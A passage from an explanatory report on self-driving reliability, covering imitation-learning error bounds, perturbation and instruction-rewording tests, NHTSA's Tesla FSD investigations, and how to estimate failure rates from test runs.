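Later work has produced several partial remedies. The 2019 method trains a network that can work with many different sets of possible causes, then tries them in the environment to find which set leads to good driving or control. Its developers tested it only in simplified, synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the misleading cue from the braking example, the previous action, and its remedy needs no trial runs during training. Pfrommer and colleagues start the system from deliberately chosen states and hide cues that do not influence the expert's actions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a real cause, but they tested it on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm, not on driving.

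The problem persists in driving research. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) designed their controller around a list of objects so that they could move or delete one object at a time and see how the planned path changed. They argue that researchers should now focus more on varied, less biased training data.

### Rewording an instruction

Some experimental controllers take their route as text, so the wording is part of the input x. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested two of them, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on CARLA routes, changing only the instruction and keeping the map, weather, traffic density and seed the same. For example, an order to proceed ahead and make a left turn became "Just up ahead, take a left." In another set, they added typing errors or changed the capitalization. The table shows the average driving scores.

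| Controller | Routes | Original wording | Reworded | Typing errors and capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | Short | 70.4 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| LMDrive | Full set | 35.6 | 40.8 | 45.1 |
| BEVDriver | Short | 70.2 | 61.2 | 69.7 |
| BEVDriver | Full set | 48.9 | 43.3 | 42.8 |

The same kind of change that lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points on the short routes raised it by 5 to 9 points on the full set. Even when the car made the correct turn, rewording the instruction could change when it began to turn and how tightly it steered. Vague instructions that left out the direction of the turn also lowered the scores, but they no longer contained the information the car needed.

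The size of these effects is uncertain because Hamid and colleagues do not report repeated runs with the original wording, so some of the differences could be run-to-run variance. LMDrive's score on the full set rose by 9 points when the typing errors came from a fixed template but fell by 5 when a language model wrote them. The large drops on the short routes appeared with both methods, which makes them more credible.

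### Glare, fog and dust

In poor visibility, a self-driving car can fail to respond to a hazard because the hazard hardly changes its camera image. In fog, the contrast between a car and its background falls exponentially with distance, and by a common definition, visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and a stationary car would differ from the road by 40 brightness steps out of 255 in clear air. The difference is about 7 steps at 60 metres, 2 steps at 100 metres, and less than half a step at 150 metres. Because the image stores brightness in whole steps, a frame with the car at 150 metres is almost the same as one without it. The controller cannot respond to a difference that is missing from its input, so it has to recognise that visibility is poor and slow down or alert the driver.

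NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's FSD since 17 October 2024, when it opened an inquiry because of four reported crashes in reduced visibility. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the problem as a failure to react appropriately to such conditions. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and narrowed the question to whether FSD detects that its view is degraded and warns the driver in time.

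NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of that first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had introduced the detection system in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier.

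NHTSA then upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, its more detailed stage. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency is also examining whether six more crashes are related. The analysis was still open in autumn 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

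In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. The request shows that the warning system has its own decision boundary. NHTSA asks for the threshold at which an alert appears, and for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses. If Tesla required a score of 0.9 instead of 0.8 for an alert, drivers would get fewer false alarms, but a fog bank that scored 0.85 would no longer trigger one. The agency asks whether updates that reduced false braking also led to missed alerts like this. It also asks why Tesla changed the degraded-view alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

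Crash reports alone are not enough to answer these questions, because they leave out the drives on which nothing happened. Nine crashes in 10,000 encounters with glare would be far more alarming than nine in 100 million. NHTSA therefore asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures will not show how many miles were driven in fog or low sun. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA about limitations in its data and labelling, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

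A report also cannot show what the same car would have done without the glare. Finding out would require replaying the recording with the glare removed or repeating the approach under a clear sky. A crash can count towards the inquiry even if FSD was not steering at impact, because the agency includes any case in which the system was on at some point in the 15 seconds before. Published records often lack basic facts as well. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal files. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this and that the police had not released the software version.

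### Larger models and more data

Tesla has argued publicly that all these failures will disappear as networks grow and train on more driving data. One of the posts that NHTSA asks the company to justify cites the huge mileage of Tesla's fleet and concludes that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

In *Fail2Drive*, the newer controllers TF++ and SimLingo successfully completed 61 and 55 percent of the altered routes, against 31 percent for TCP, a simple network with one camera. But they also lost more of their original success than TCP did. The relative drop was 22 percent for TF++ and 31 percent for SimLingo, compared with 20 percent for TCP. SimLingo builds on a model that had already learned from large amounts of images and text. Orion, which also includes a language model, lost only 12 percent, but its original success rate was just 52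 percent. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that pre-training on images and text does not necessarily help a controller to generalise.

These comparisons are a weak test of scale, because the controllers differ in sensors, design and training data as well as size. A proper test would be to train one design at several sizes and with several amounts of data, and measure the same boundaries for each version. The networks are also small by current standards. SimLingo's language model has about one billion weights, and those in the *ICR-Drive* tests have about seven billion. A carmaker with millions of cars can collect far more varied scenes than CARLA offers.

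Tesla claims that a vision network trained on millions of internet videos improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The notes do not give the number of interventions or miles behind this figure, and no outside test has confirmed it. Even if the figure is accurate, it is an average, and a decision boundary that moves away from thousands of junctions can move closer to a junction where the old version had always behaved well.

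Bulat and colleagues observed a shift of this kind when they gave the warehouse robot more training with demonstrations from two aisle layouts and tested it on a third, with stacked cartons. Before the extra training, the robot passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs at passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs at blocked ones. After they retrained the whole network, it passed cleanly in all 35 runs at passable gaps but drove into the cartons in all 15 runs at blocked ones.

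## How feedback enlarges or removes small differences

The tests with narrowing gaps covered one decision at a time. A drive involves thousands of commands, and in closed loop each command changes the next input. If a car is 10 cm further left than it was at the same spot yesterday, the controller steers slightly differently, and a moment later the two paths may be 9 cm or 11 cm apart.

Suppose every step multiplies the difference by the same factor a. After n steps, a starting difference d_0 has become

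d_n = aⁿ × d_0

If a controller multiplies the difference between two drives by 0.9 at each step, a 10 cm difference shrinks to 1.2 cm after 20 steps. If it multiplies the difference by 1.1 instead, the drives end up 67 cm apart, which is most of the 0.9 metres that a car has on each side in a standard US lane. After a single step, the differences would have been 9 cm with the first controller and 11 cm with the second.

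The road also keeps adding new differences. If ruts push the car another centimetre to the same side at every step, a factor of 0.9 keeps the resulting offset below 10 cm, because at 10 cm the controller would remove a centimetre per step, as much as the ruts add. With a factor of 1.1, the offset from these pushes alone reaches 57 cm after 20 steps and keeps growing.

### Why most drives look alike

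Lane centring usually shrinks differences, because it steers every car back towards the middle of the lane. In the PID example at 15 m/s, each swing was about a tenth the size of the one a full cycle earlier. Two drives that enter a straight road 30 cm apart are therefore about 3 cm apart after one cycle, or some 90 metres. A passenger would not notice the remaining difference, though the camera never records the same frame twice.

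The factor depends on the conditions. With the same gains at 40 m/s, that car's swings roughly doubled with each cycle. Differences can also shrink within one car but grow from one car to the next, as when a line of cars with adaptive cruise control amplifies a small change in speed.

Lane centring does not correct a car's position along the road. If two cars drive at the same speed one second apart, they stay one second apart, so the factor for this difference is exactly 1. The gap is usually harmless, but at a traffic light one car may get through while the other has to stop.

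### Two cars one second apart

Suppose two identical cars running the same release leave for the same destination one second apart. The first reaches a junction just before the light changes and drives through. The second stops and waits 45 seconds. When it sets off again, a bus has pulled out ahead of it, and at the next junction it meets a queue that the first car did not encounter. It changes lane to pass the bus, while the first car stayed in its lane throughout. Both cars would have done the same in the same traffic, but someone comparing the two drives might conclude that the software was inconsistent.

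The difference between the two drives stayed at one second for several minutes, then jumped to 45 seconds at a single point, and from there the drives had little in common. This branching can happen even when both controllers are stable, and it follows different rules from gradual growth.

When a difference grows gradually, a smaller initial difference leads to a smaller final one. If the drives in the first example had started 5 cm apart instead of 10 cm, they would be 34 cm apart after 20 steps instead of 67 cm. With branching, a smaller initial difference makes a jump less likely but does not make it smaller. If the light has a 90-second cycle and the cars arrive one second apart, it turns red between them about once in 90 arrivals. At ten such lights with unrelated timing, the chance that at least one separates the cars is about 11 percent. If the cars had left half a second apart, the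 chance at each light would be half as large, but the wait would still be 45 seconds.

Traffic lights can also remove differences. If two cars arrive 20 seconds apart during the same red phase, they leave about two seconds apart.

A controller can also make two similar drives diverge when it is near a decision boundary. For example, a small difference can determine whether the car overtakes a cyclist before a bend or waits.

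### Compounding error in imitation learning

A hand-written lane-keeping law covers offsets of every size, but a network trained on human driving may have had no large offsets in its training data. Small errors by the network can then take the car into situations where the network makes larger errors. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it,

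cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

The expert is the person or program whose driving the network copies, and T is the number of steps. The bound assumes that each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, measured only in situations the expert's driving led to.

The worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose that at each step the network has probability ε of making its first error, and that it then gets every remaining step wrong because it no longer recognises the situation. A first error at step 1 makes all T steps wrong, one at step 2 makes T − 1 steps wrong, and so on. With ε = 0.001, a drive of 100 steps contains about 5 wrong steps on average, and a drive of 200 steps about 19. If every error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

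Some problems do show quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But the bound is of little use for a long drive. With the same ε, it allows every step of a 1,000-step drive to be wrong, and a controller that issues 20 commands a second reaches 1,000 steps in 50 seconds.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. First an expert drives, and the network trains on the recording. Then the network drives while the expert notes the correct action for each situation it gets into. The researchers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the network on all of them and repeat the process, so the network learns what to do after its own mistakes.

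The extra cost is then at most u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error in situations that the learner's own driving produces, so it may be larger than the ε in the first bound, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If a car drifts towards the kerb and the expert can bring it back in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action leaves the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. The proof also requires enough rounds of training, a suitable error measure and, in its simplest form, unlimited data in each round.

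The researchers tested this on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. The learner steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Recording more laps by the human player did not help, because most of the laps were very similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of training data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen.

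Quadratic growth can be avoided even without an expert who labels the learner's mistakes, according to later theoretical work by Foster, Block and Misra (2024), *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. The cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that every decision is made by one network that could represent the expert exactly.

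But such results require the learner to match most of the expert's actions exactly. A learner can do this when it chooses among a few separate actions, such as the buttons in a game, but a steering angle can take any value, so the learner's choice will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the learner's error can then grow exponentially with T. This can happen even if the expert acts smoothly and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance shrink by at least a constant factor per step. In their simulated example, random commands eventually kept the system closer to its target than any of the learned controllers did.

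Simchowitz and colleagues also found that a controller did better in their simulation when it planned several actions and carried them out as a block. They found that demonstrations can also keep small differences from growing if they cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert's actions stabilise the system. A human driver who wanders a little within the lane and keeps correcting may therefore be a better teacher than one who holds the centre perfectly.

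These bounds compare a learner with its expert in the worst case, so they do not predict how far two drives of one release will diverge. But they suggest why nine drives can look the same and the tenth can go wrong. On most trips, the differences stay within the range that the training data cover, and the controller shrinks them. If a gust or a late correction takes the car outside that range, the controller may no longer shrink the differences.

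### Learning to recover

The best-known historical example in driving is *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a network that the robotaxi company Waymo trained on about 60 days of human driving. It received a drawn top-down view of the road, traffic lights and other vehicles instead of camera images, and it output a path for the car.

Trained by imitation alone, the network followed lanes and stopped at red lights well in simulation. The researchers then started it 20 times on the approach to a curve, each time away from the lane centre and pointing slightly the wrong way, and it never recovered.

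The researchers therefore created artificial examples of recovery. In recorded drives, they shifted the car by up to half a metre forwards or back and to either side, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the human had driven. After training on these examples, the network recovered from the 10 slower starts out of 20. It recovered from all 20 once the researchers also penalised predicted collisions and driving off the road, and gave less weight to copying the human.

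A test on recordings alone would have favoured the version that hit a parked car more often. On 10,000 recorded examples, the pure-imitation network predicted the human's path more accurately than the final version. But when Bansal and colleagues placed a parked car in its way in simulation, it collided in about half of the runs, against 10 percent for the final version. The final version was not better at everything. Behind a slow car, it twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car, but the researchers published videos of those drives without success rates.

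Training now often includes the network's own mistakes as well as invented ones. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that DAgger is hard to use on a large scale because it relies on labelling by hand. Newer methods therefore generate the corrections automatically. The paper's own method, which predicts the paths of road users, lets the model drift off course and then trains it against the path the road user actually took.

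*Lao Siji* (2026) applies both ideas to openpilot's driving model. The model's training data include 70,000 recorded frames, altered to show the view from a car up to a metre out of position, and situations the model reached while driving in simulation. The retraining changed the weights by only 3.9 percent overall. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) runs an expert program alongside SimLingo, one of the controllers from the blocked-lane tests. In simulation, SimLingo comes much closer to collisions than the driving in its training data did, so it has learned from few examples of such close calls.

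In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested UniAD, an end-to-end network trained on recordings, in a photorealistic simulator. It completed 39.4 percent of the route on average. They then added a network, trained on simulated deviations, that corrects UniAD's paths, and another that picks the most promising of several corrected paths. Route completion rose to 93.6 percent, and the score for avoiding collisions rose from 56.9 to 76.4 out of 100. Because they added both networks, these increases do not measure the effect of training on deviations alone.

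### The same disturbances on recordings and on a street

Most of these comparisons took place in simulators. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied the same perturbations to recordings and to a real Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocking the right-hand side.

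The researchers tested two systems. One is a small end-to-end network, trained on 150 drives along the same street, that turns camera images into steering commands. The other is a modular system that detects obstacles with LiDAR and plans a path around them. Of the 72 perturbations, 41 alter the camera image, for example with blur, glare or artificial snow, and 31 alter the LiDAR data.

First, the researchers altered a two-minute recording and compared the outputs with those from the original. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computer to see which perturbations ran fast enough. Five camera perturbations, including fog, took longer than the 33 milliseconds available per frame, and two snow simulations for LiDAR took more than 20 seconds per scan. They excluded these and others that were too slow. Finally, they applied the rest to the live sensor data while the car drove itself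 at 20 km/h, starting at the highest severity and lowering it after each failure. The camera tests used a shorter part of the street with two turns.

For the camera network, the error on recordings is the average squared change in the steering-wheel angle, in radians. The table shows some of the results, with severity on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change to the camera image | Error on recordings | Result on the street |
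|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Finished only at severity 1 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at severity 5 |
| Histogram equalisation (spreads out the brightness values) | 0.65 | Finished at severity 5, with very jerky steering |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Finished at severity 2, steered too sharply at 3 to 5 |
| High-pass filter (keeps edges, removes gradual changes in brightness) | 0.10 | Finished at severity 4, collided at 5 |

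The high-pass filter typically changed the steering-wheel angle by 18 degrees on the recording, and by about as much at every severity. With the filter applied on the street, the car collided after 96 percent of the route. Artificial raindrops typically changed the angle by 51 degrees on the recording, yet the car finished the route with the strongest version.

Such reversals are possible partly because squaring discards an error's direction and averaging discards its timing. Suppose the front wheels of a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase are one degree off at 20 km/h. If the error is always to the left and the controller does not correct it, the car moves 87 cm sideways in three seconds. If the error switches sides with every frame, 30 times a second, the car moves about 1 cm. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. Timing matters too, because an error beside a parked car can cause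 a collision that the same error on a clear stretch would not.

The study also measured how far the car strayed from its usual path before it failed. When a rectangle covered part of the camera image, the average distance was 0.91 metres in the runs that failed and 0.75 metres in those that finished, which suggests a gradual drift. With the high-pass filter, the averages were 0.80 and 0.83 metres, so the failed runs had not strayed further beforehand. The collision seems to have come from a sudden divergence at one point on the street rather than from a slowly growing error.

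Across all the camera tests, perturbations that caused larger errors on recordings tended to cause more failures on the street. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both tests put the perturbations in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst combinations of perturbation and severity on recordings were among the five worst on the street. This is weak evidence that the tests disagree, because they give only one outcome for each combination, so more than 30 combinations tie for the highest failure rate. The strongest snowflakes, for example, led to poor results in both tests.

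The LiDAR system showed a similar mismatch. With isolated false points added to the scan, the system kept 96 percent of its detections on the recording, but the car failed at all three severities. With points randomly removed, the system kept only 74 percent, yet the car finished at the highest severity. During the real drives, the researchers saw parked vehicles disappear from the system's detections for a few frames and then reappear. They suspect this disrupted the planner, which had to change the path each time. An average over a recording doesn't show these gaps, because it is the same whether the missed detections are scattered or occur in a row just before an obstacle.

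### Retraining with altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network on the original training images plus one altered copy of each, with the perturbation and its severity chosen at random. Both versions of the network drove the full 450 metres three times in each of five real conditions.

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finished 3 of 3 | Finished 3 of 3 |
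| Wet ground | Finished 1 of 3, left the road once, collided once | Finished 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | Finished 0 of 3 | Finished 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | Finished 0 of 3 | Finished 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | Finished 0 of 3 | Finished 3 of 3 |

In total, the retrained network finished all 15 runs and the original finished 4 of 15. The retrained network also stayed closer to the usual path in normal conditions. The artificial effects did not have to look realistic to help, which is useful to developers who cannot wait for every kind of weather.

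The original network never finished with real raindrops, although it had finished with the strongest artificial ones. The longer route may explain part of this, but artificial drops evidently don't reliably predict the effect of real ones. No third network received the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself.

All of these results come from one car on one street. The researchers trained the camera network on that same street in autumn and tested it in winter. The network is also far simpler than those in current production cars. Most importantly, there were few repeats. With only one run each at severities 4 and 5, nobody can tell whether the stronger high-pass filter caused the collision or the car would have collided in some runs at either severity. Even three successes in three runs are compatible with a true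 success rate as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Pooling the retrained network's 12 runs in difficult conditions raises that limit to 78 percent.

### Noise in closed-loop tests

These small numbers support an objection to road and simulator tests, which is that a closed-loop test measures the same controller as a test on a recording, with added noise. With a recording, an engineer can change one thing, keep every other pixel the same and attribute the entire change in steering to it, but on the street parked cars move, the light changes and the speed varies slightly. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports part of this objection, listing the simulator's physics, the details of the low-level controller and chance events among the reasons closed-loop and open-loop scores disagree.

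But noise alone would not favour one network over the other. In the retraining experiment, runs alternated between the two versions, and all 11 failures happened to the original. If both had been equally likely to fail in every run, that would occur about once in 40,000 experiments. Runs under the same low sun are not fully independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation. In the camera tests, most failures also fell into five clusters, at the start, in the middle and near the end of the route. In one cluster, cars turned too little in a bend and then drifted into parked vehicles.

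Recordings also make the test itself less accurate, because each one contains only one of several acceptable actions. If the human driver overtook a parked van immediately and the network would have waited for an oncoming car, the test counts the difference as an error, even if waiting would have been safer.

A better score can remove part of this problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving systems on recordings and in the CARLA simulator. The distance between the planned path and the human's path had no reliable relation to driving quality in the simulator. A score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality in the simulator. Some systems still ranked differently on the two measures, and eight systems is a small sample. An engineer can reasonably begin with such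 a score to discard weak versions with little computation.

Even a high score on a recorded drive does not show whether a controller can recover from its own mistakes, because its commands never move the recorded car. ChauffeurNet's failure to return to the lane centre appeared only when the researchers moved the car off its usual path. In closed loop, where the network's commands move the car, its own errors can also push the car off that path.

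Closed-loop tests also measure how much the outcome varies. On wet ground, the original network left the street on one run, collided on another and finished on the third. Replaying a recording of any of those runs would not show that the next wet drive might end differently.

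## What can be predicted about a fixed release

Different forecasts about a release need different evidence. A driver turning into a wet street wants to know what the car will do in the next minute. An engineer wants to know how often the release leaves the road on wet streets, and a regulator wants to know how often it fails across all the cars that run it. A release can have a steady failure rate across a fleet even though nobody can tell which drives will go wrong.

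### One drive, one context or a whole fleet

Predicting a single drive exactly would require the release, the car's internal state and every future input, including the effects of other drivers' actions.

Many smaller predictions are still reliable. The controller from the earlier example, which enters any gap it measures as wider than 2.80 metres, will almost certainly enter a 3-metre gap and will probably enter a 2.85-metre one.

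A random draw inside the controller would add to this uncertainty. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence page for the company's request for exemptions from European driver-assistance rules, describes the car's path as the result of "a continuous probabilistic optimization". Tesla does not say there whether identical inputs could lead to different paths.

To forecast how often a release fails in one context, such as a particular junction in low sun, an engineer has to define the conditions and what counts as a failure. The engineer then needs to count the passes as well as the failures. A fleet forecast needs such a rate for every context, and the share of driving that takes place in each:

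overall failure rate = sum over all contexts of (share of driving × failure rate there)

Suppose a release fails once per 1,000 km in normal conditions and 20 times per 1,000 km in glare. For a driver who covers 2 percent of the distance in glare, the overall rate is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 failures per 1,000 km

For a commuter who drives into the low sun and covers 15 percent in glare, it is

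0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 3.85 failures per 1,000 km

The commuter's car fails 2.8 times as often as the other driver's, although both run the same software with the same weights. If the two drivers compared their experiences, each might suspect that the other had a different version.

By the same sum, a better release can have a higher overall failure rate. Suppose an update cuts the failure rates in both conditions by 10 percent, to 0.9 and 18, but arrives in autumn, when glare rises from 2 to 5 percent of the first driver's driving. The overall rate then rises from 1.38 to 1.76.

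The failure rate in dangerous situations matters a great deal because rare contexts can contribute so much to the overall risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) compares two assumed failure rates for such situations, one ten times the other. In the model, the probability of a minor accident within 9,100 hours of operation was about 0.1 percent with the lower rate and 1.2 percent with the higher rate.

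### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose a release fails with probability p on each pass through a junction, independently of the other passes. The chance of n clean passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure probability that n clean passes leave open at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean passes in a row | Failure probability could still be as high as |
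|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

A car that has handled a roundabout well ten times may therefore still fail there one time in four. A commuter who drives through the roundabout twice every working day needs about seven months to reach 300 passes. By then the season has changed, and a new release has probably replaced the old one.

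The limits also apply only to the contexts that the passes sampled. If 6 of the 300 clean passes took place in glare, the failure probability in glare could still be as high as 39 percent.

The formula assumes that the passes are independent, but on a road they often aren't. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, separates tests whose results vary by pure chance from tests in which something in the program or its surroundings changes between runs. The formula works for chance variation, such as the order in which parallel calculations finish, but it can mislead when all the passes are driven in the same light.

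Böhme suggests using the turning point test as a simple check for drift. If an engineer measures the car's distance from the lane centre at the same spot on 30 drives and the values vary only by chance, about 19 of the 28 inner values should be turning points, meaning they are either higher than both neighbours or lower than both. Far fewer would suggest that the values are drifting. As a remedy, Böhme proposes starting each test from exactly the same stored state, including everything around the program, which is practical in a simulator but not on a street.

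The same clean passes also justify more confidence in a release if there was already good reason to trust it. Suppose an engineer thinks a release has either a 0.1 percent or a 20 percent chance of failing on each pass through a junction. If the engineer initially considers the two equally likely, ten clean passes raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 90 percent. If earlier tests had already raised that probability to 90 percent, the same ten passes raise it to 99 percent.

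A single failure proves that the release can fail but gives little information about how often it does. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a program with an estimated failure rate of 0.003 and a permitted rate of 0.001. If the estimate comes from 3 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0087, so the program may still meet the limit. With 30 failures in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.0020 to 0.0043, so the program clearly exceeds the limit.

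Testers can also mislead themselves by stopping when the result looks good. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* addresses this with an interval that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Like the fleet formula, the method combines an estimate of the weight of each part of the program's input with a bound on the failure rate in that part.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

For rare failures, testers can count miles instead of repeated passes. If a car drives 3/r miles without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is at most r per mile. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this kind of calculation to ask whether test driving could prove that self-driving cars are safe.

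At the time, the US had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent is harder still, because researchers would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that proving safety would require hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, so developers could not rely on test driving alone.

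Crashes are far more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Peter Bishop read from one of its graphs that a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that those miles would have to cover the same range and frequency of conditions as the miles driven by people. A million miles on sunny motorways would not show how often the cars crash in other conditions.

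Tesla's customers now provide the mileage that test fleets lacked. Tesla says they drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in North America in 2025 in cars with its newer computer, Hardware 4. But drivers supervised those miles and prevented an unknown number of crashes, so the crash rate reflects the driver and FSD together. The miles also cover many releases, and strictly, the count for a fixed release restarts at zero with every update.

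A message in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation for ignoring what developers know about a car before its first mile. The writer and colleagues instead calculate how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, and they have since extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use. The writer says strong safety claims are still hard to prove.

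### Three Teslas on the same test track

Few outsiders have repeated the same test often enough to estimate a failure rate. For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Model 3s in North Carolina and ran each of four tests ten times on each car. The same person drove every run, and parked, got out and locked the car before each one. The tests mostly concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, and its warnings to an inattentive driver.

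In the lane-shift test, a yellow line guided traffic out of a lane blocked further on by seven cones. In the lane-departure test, the driver used only cruise control and nudged the car towards the edge of the track. In the curve test, the lane markings ended before two sharp bends, and the driver ignored all requests to take over.

| Result | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shift: avoided all the cones | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
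| Lane shift: warned the driver | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane departure: neither warned nor steered back | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Curve: first warning about 120 feet in | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Curve: first warning about 670 feet in | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Curve: first warning about 1,250 feet in | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Some of these results can be used for prediction. Car 2 failed to steer around the cones every time, so its failure probability in that set-up was at least 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the other two cars, the failure probability was at most 26 percent, at the same confidence level.

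The warnings in the curve test varied differently. They came in three separate zones, and all ten in the last zone fell within 15 feet of each other. Car 2's first warning came 686 feet into the curve on average, but on every run it came either within the first 172 feet or after 1,240 feet. This is the pattern to expect near a decision boundary, and an engineer would forecast it better with two probabilities than with an average and a spread.

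Once a warning had begun, the second stage followed predictably after 10 seconds, with a typical variation of a tenth of a second. The cars also stopped themselves safely in all 30 curve runs.

The differences between cars are hard to interpret because Car 2 had a newer software version, a newer computer and all-wheel drive, and the effects of these can't be separated in the tests. Differences between tests of the same car are more useful because, according to Bauchwitz and Cummings, each car kept the same software version throughout its track tests.

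Light may explain part of the variation within Car 2. The sky was brighter on the runs with an early warning, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety (2023) later cited a follow-up study by Bauchwitz and Cummings as evidence that the sun's position could affect whether such a car warns its driver correctly.

On the motorway, Car 2 swung from side to side in its lane and repeatedly hit the rumble strip, but it improved slightly from run to run. Its owner had seen similar behaviour fade in the first hours after fast charging, and Bauchwitz and Cummings recommend studying that link. Another possible cause is an unfinished camera calibration, because Teslas sometimes recalibrate their cameras after an update and the car had received one the evening before testing. In either case the runs were not independent, and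 the average of the first ten would be a poor forecast for the next ten.

Newer comparisons are mostly informal. Drive Tesla Canada's *Testing FSD Beta with two Tesla's at the same time* describes two Model 3s running an early test version of FSD on the same route, seconds apart. Where one lane became two, one car moved left and the other stayed right. Because each car made only one pass, nobody can tell whether the cars themselves differed or whether either one would have sometimes gone left and sometimes right over ten passes.

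### A junction where failures recurred

The red-light inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2025 suggests that some failures recur reliably enough to predict. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025, file PE25012), counts 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports involving red lights. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which NHTSA had looked into with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority.

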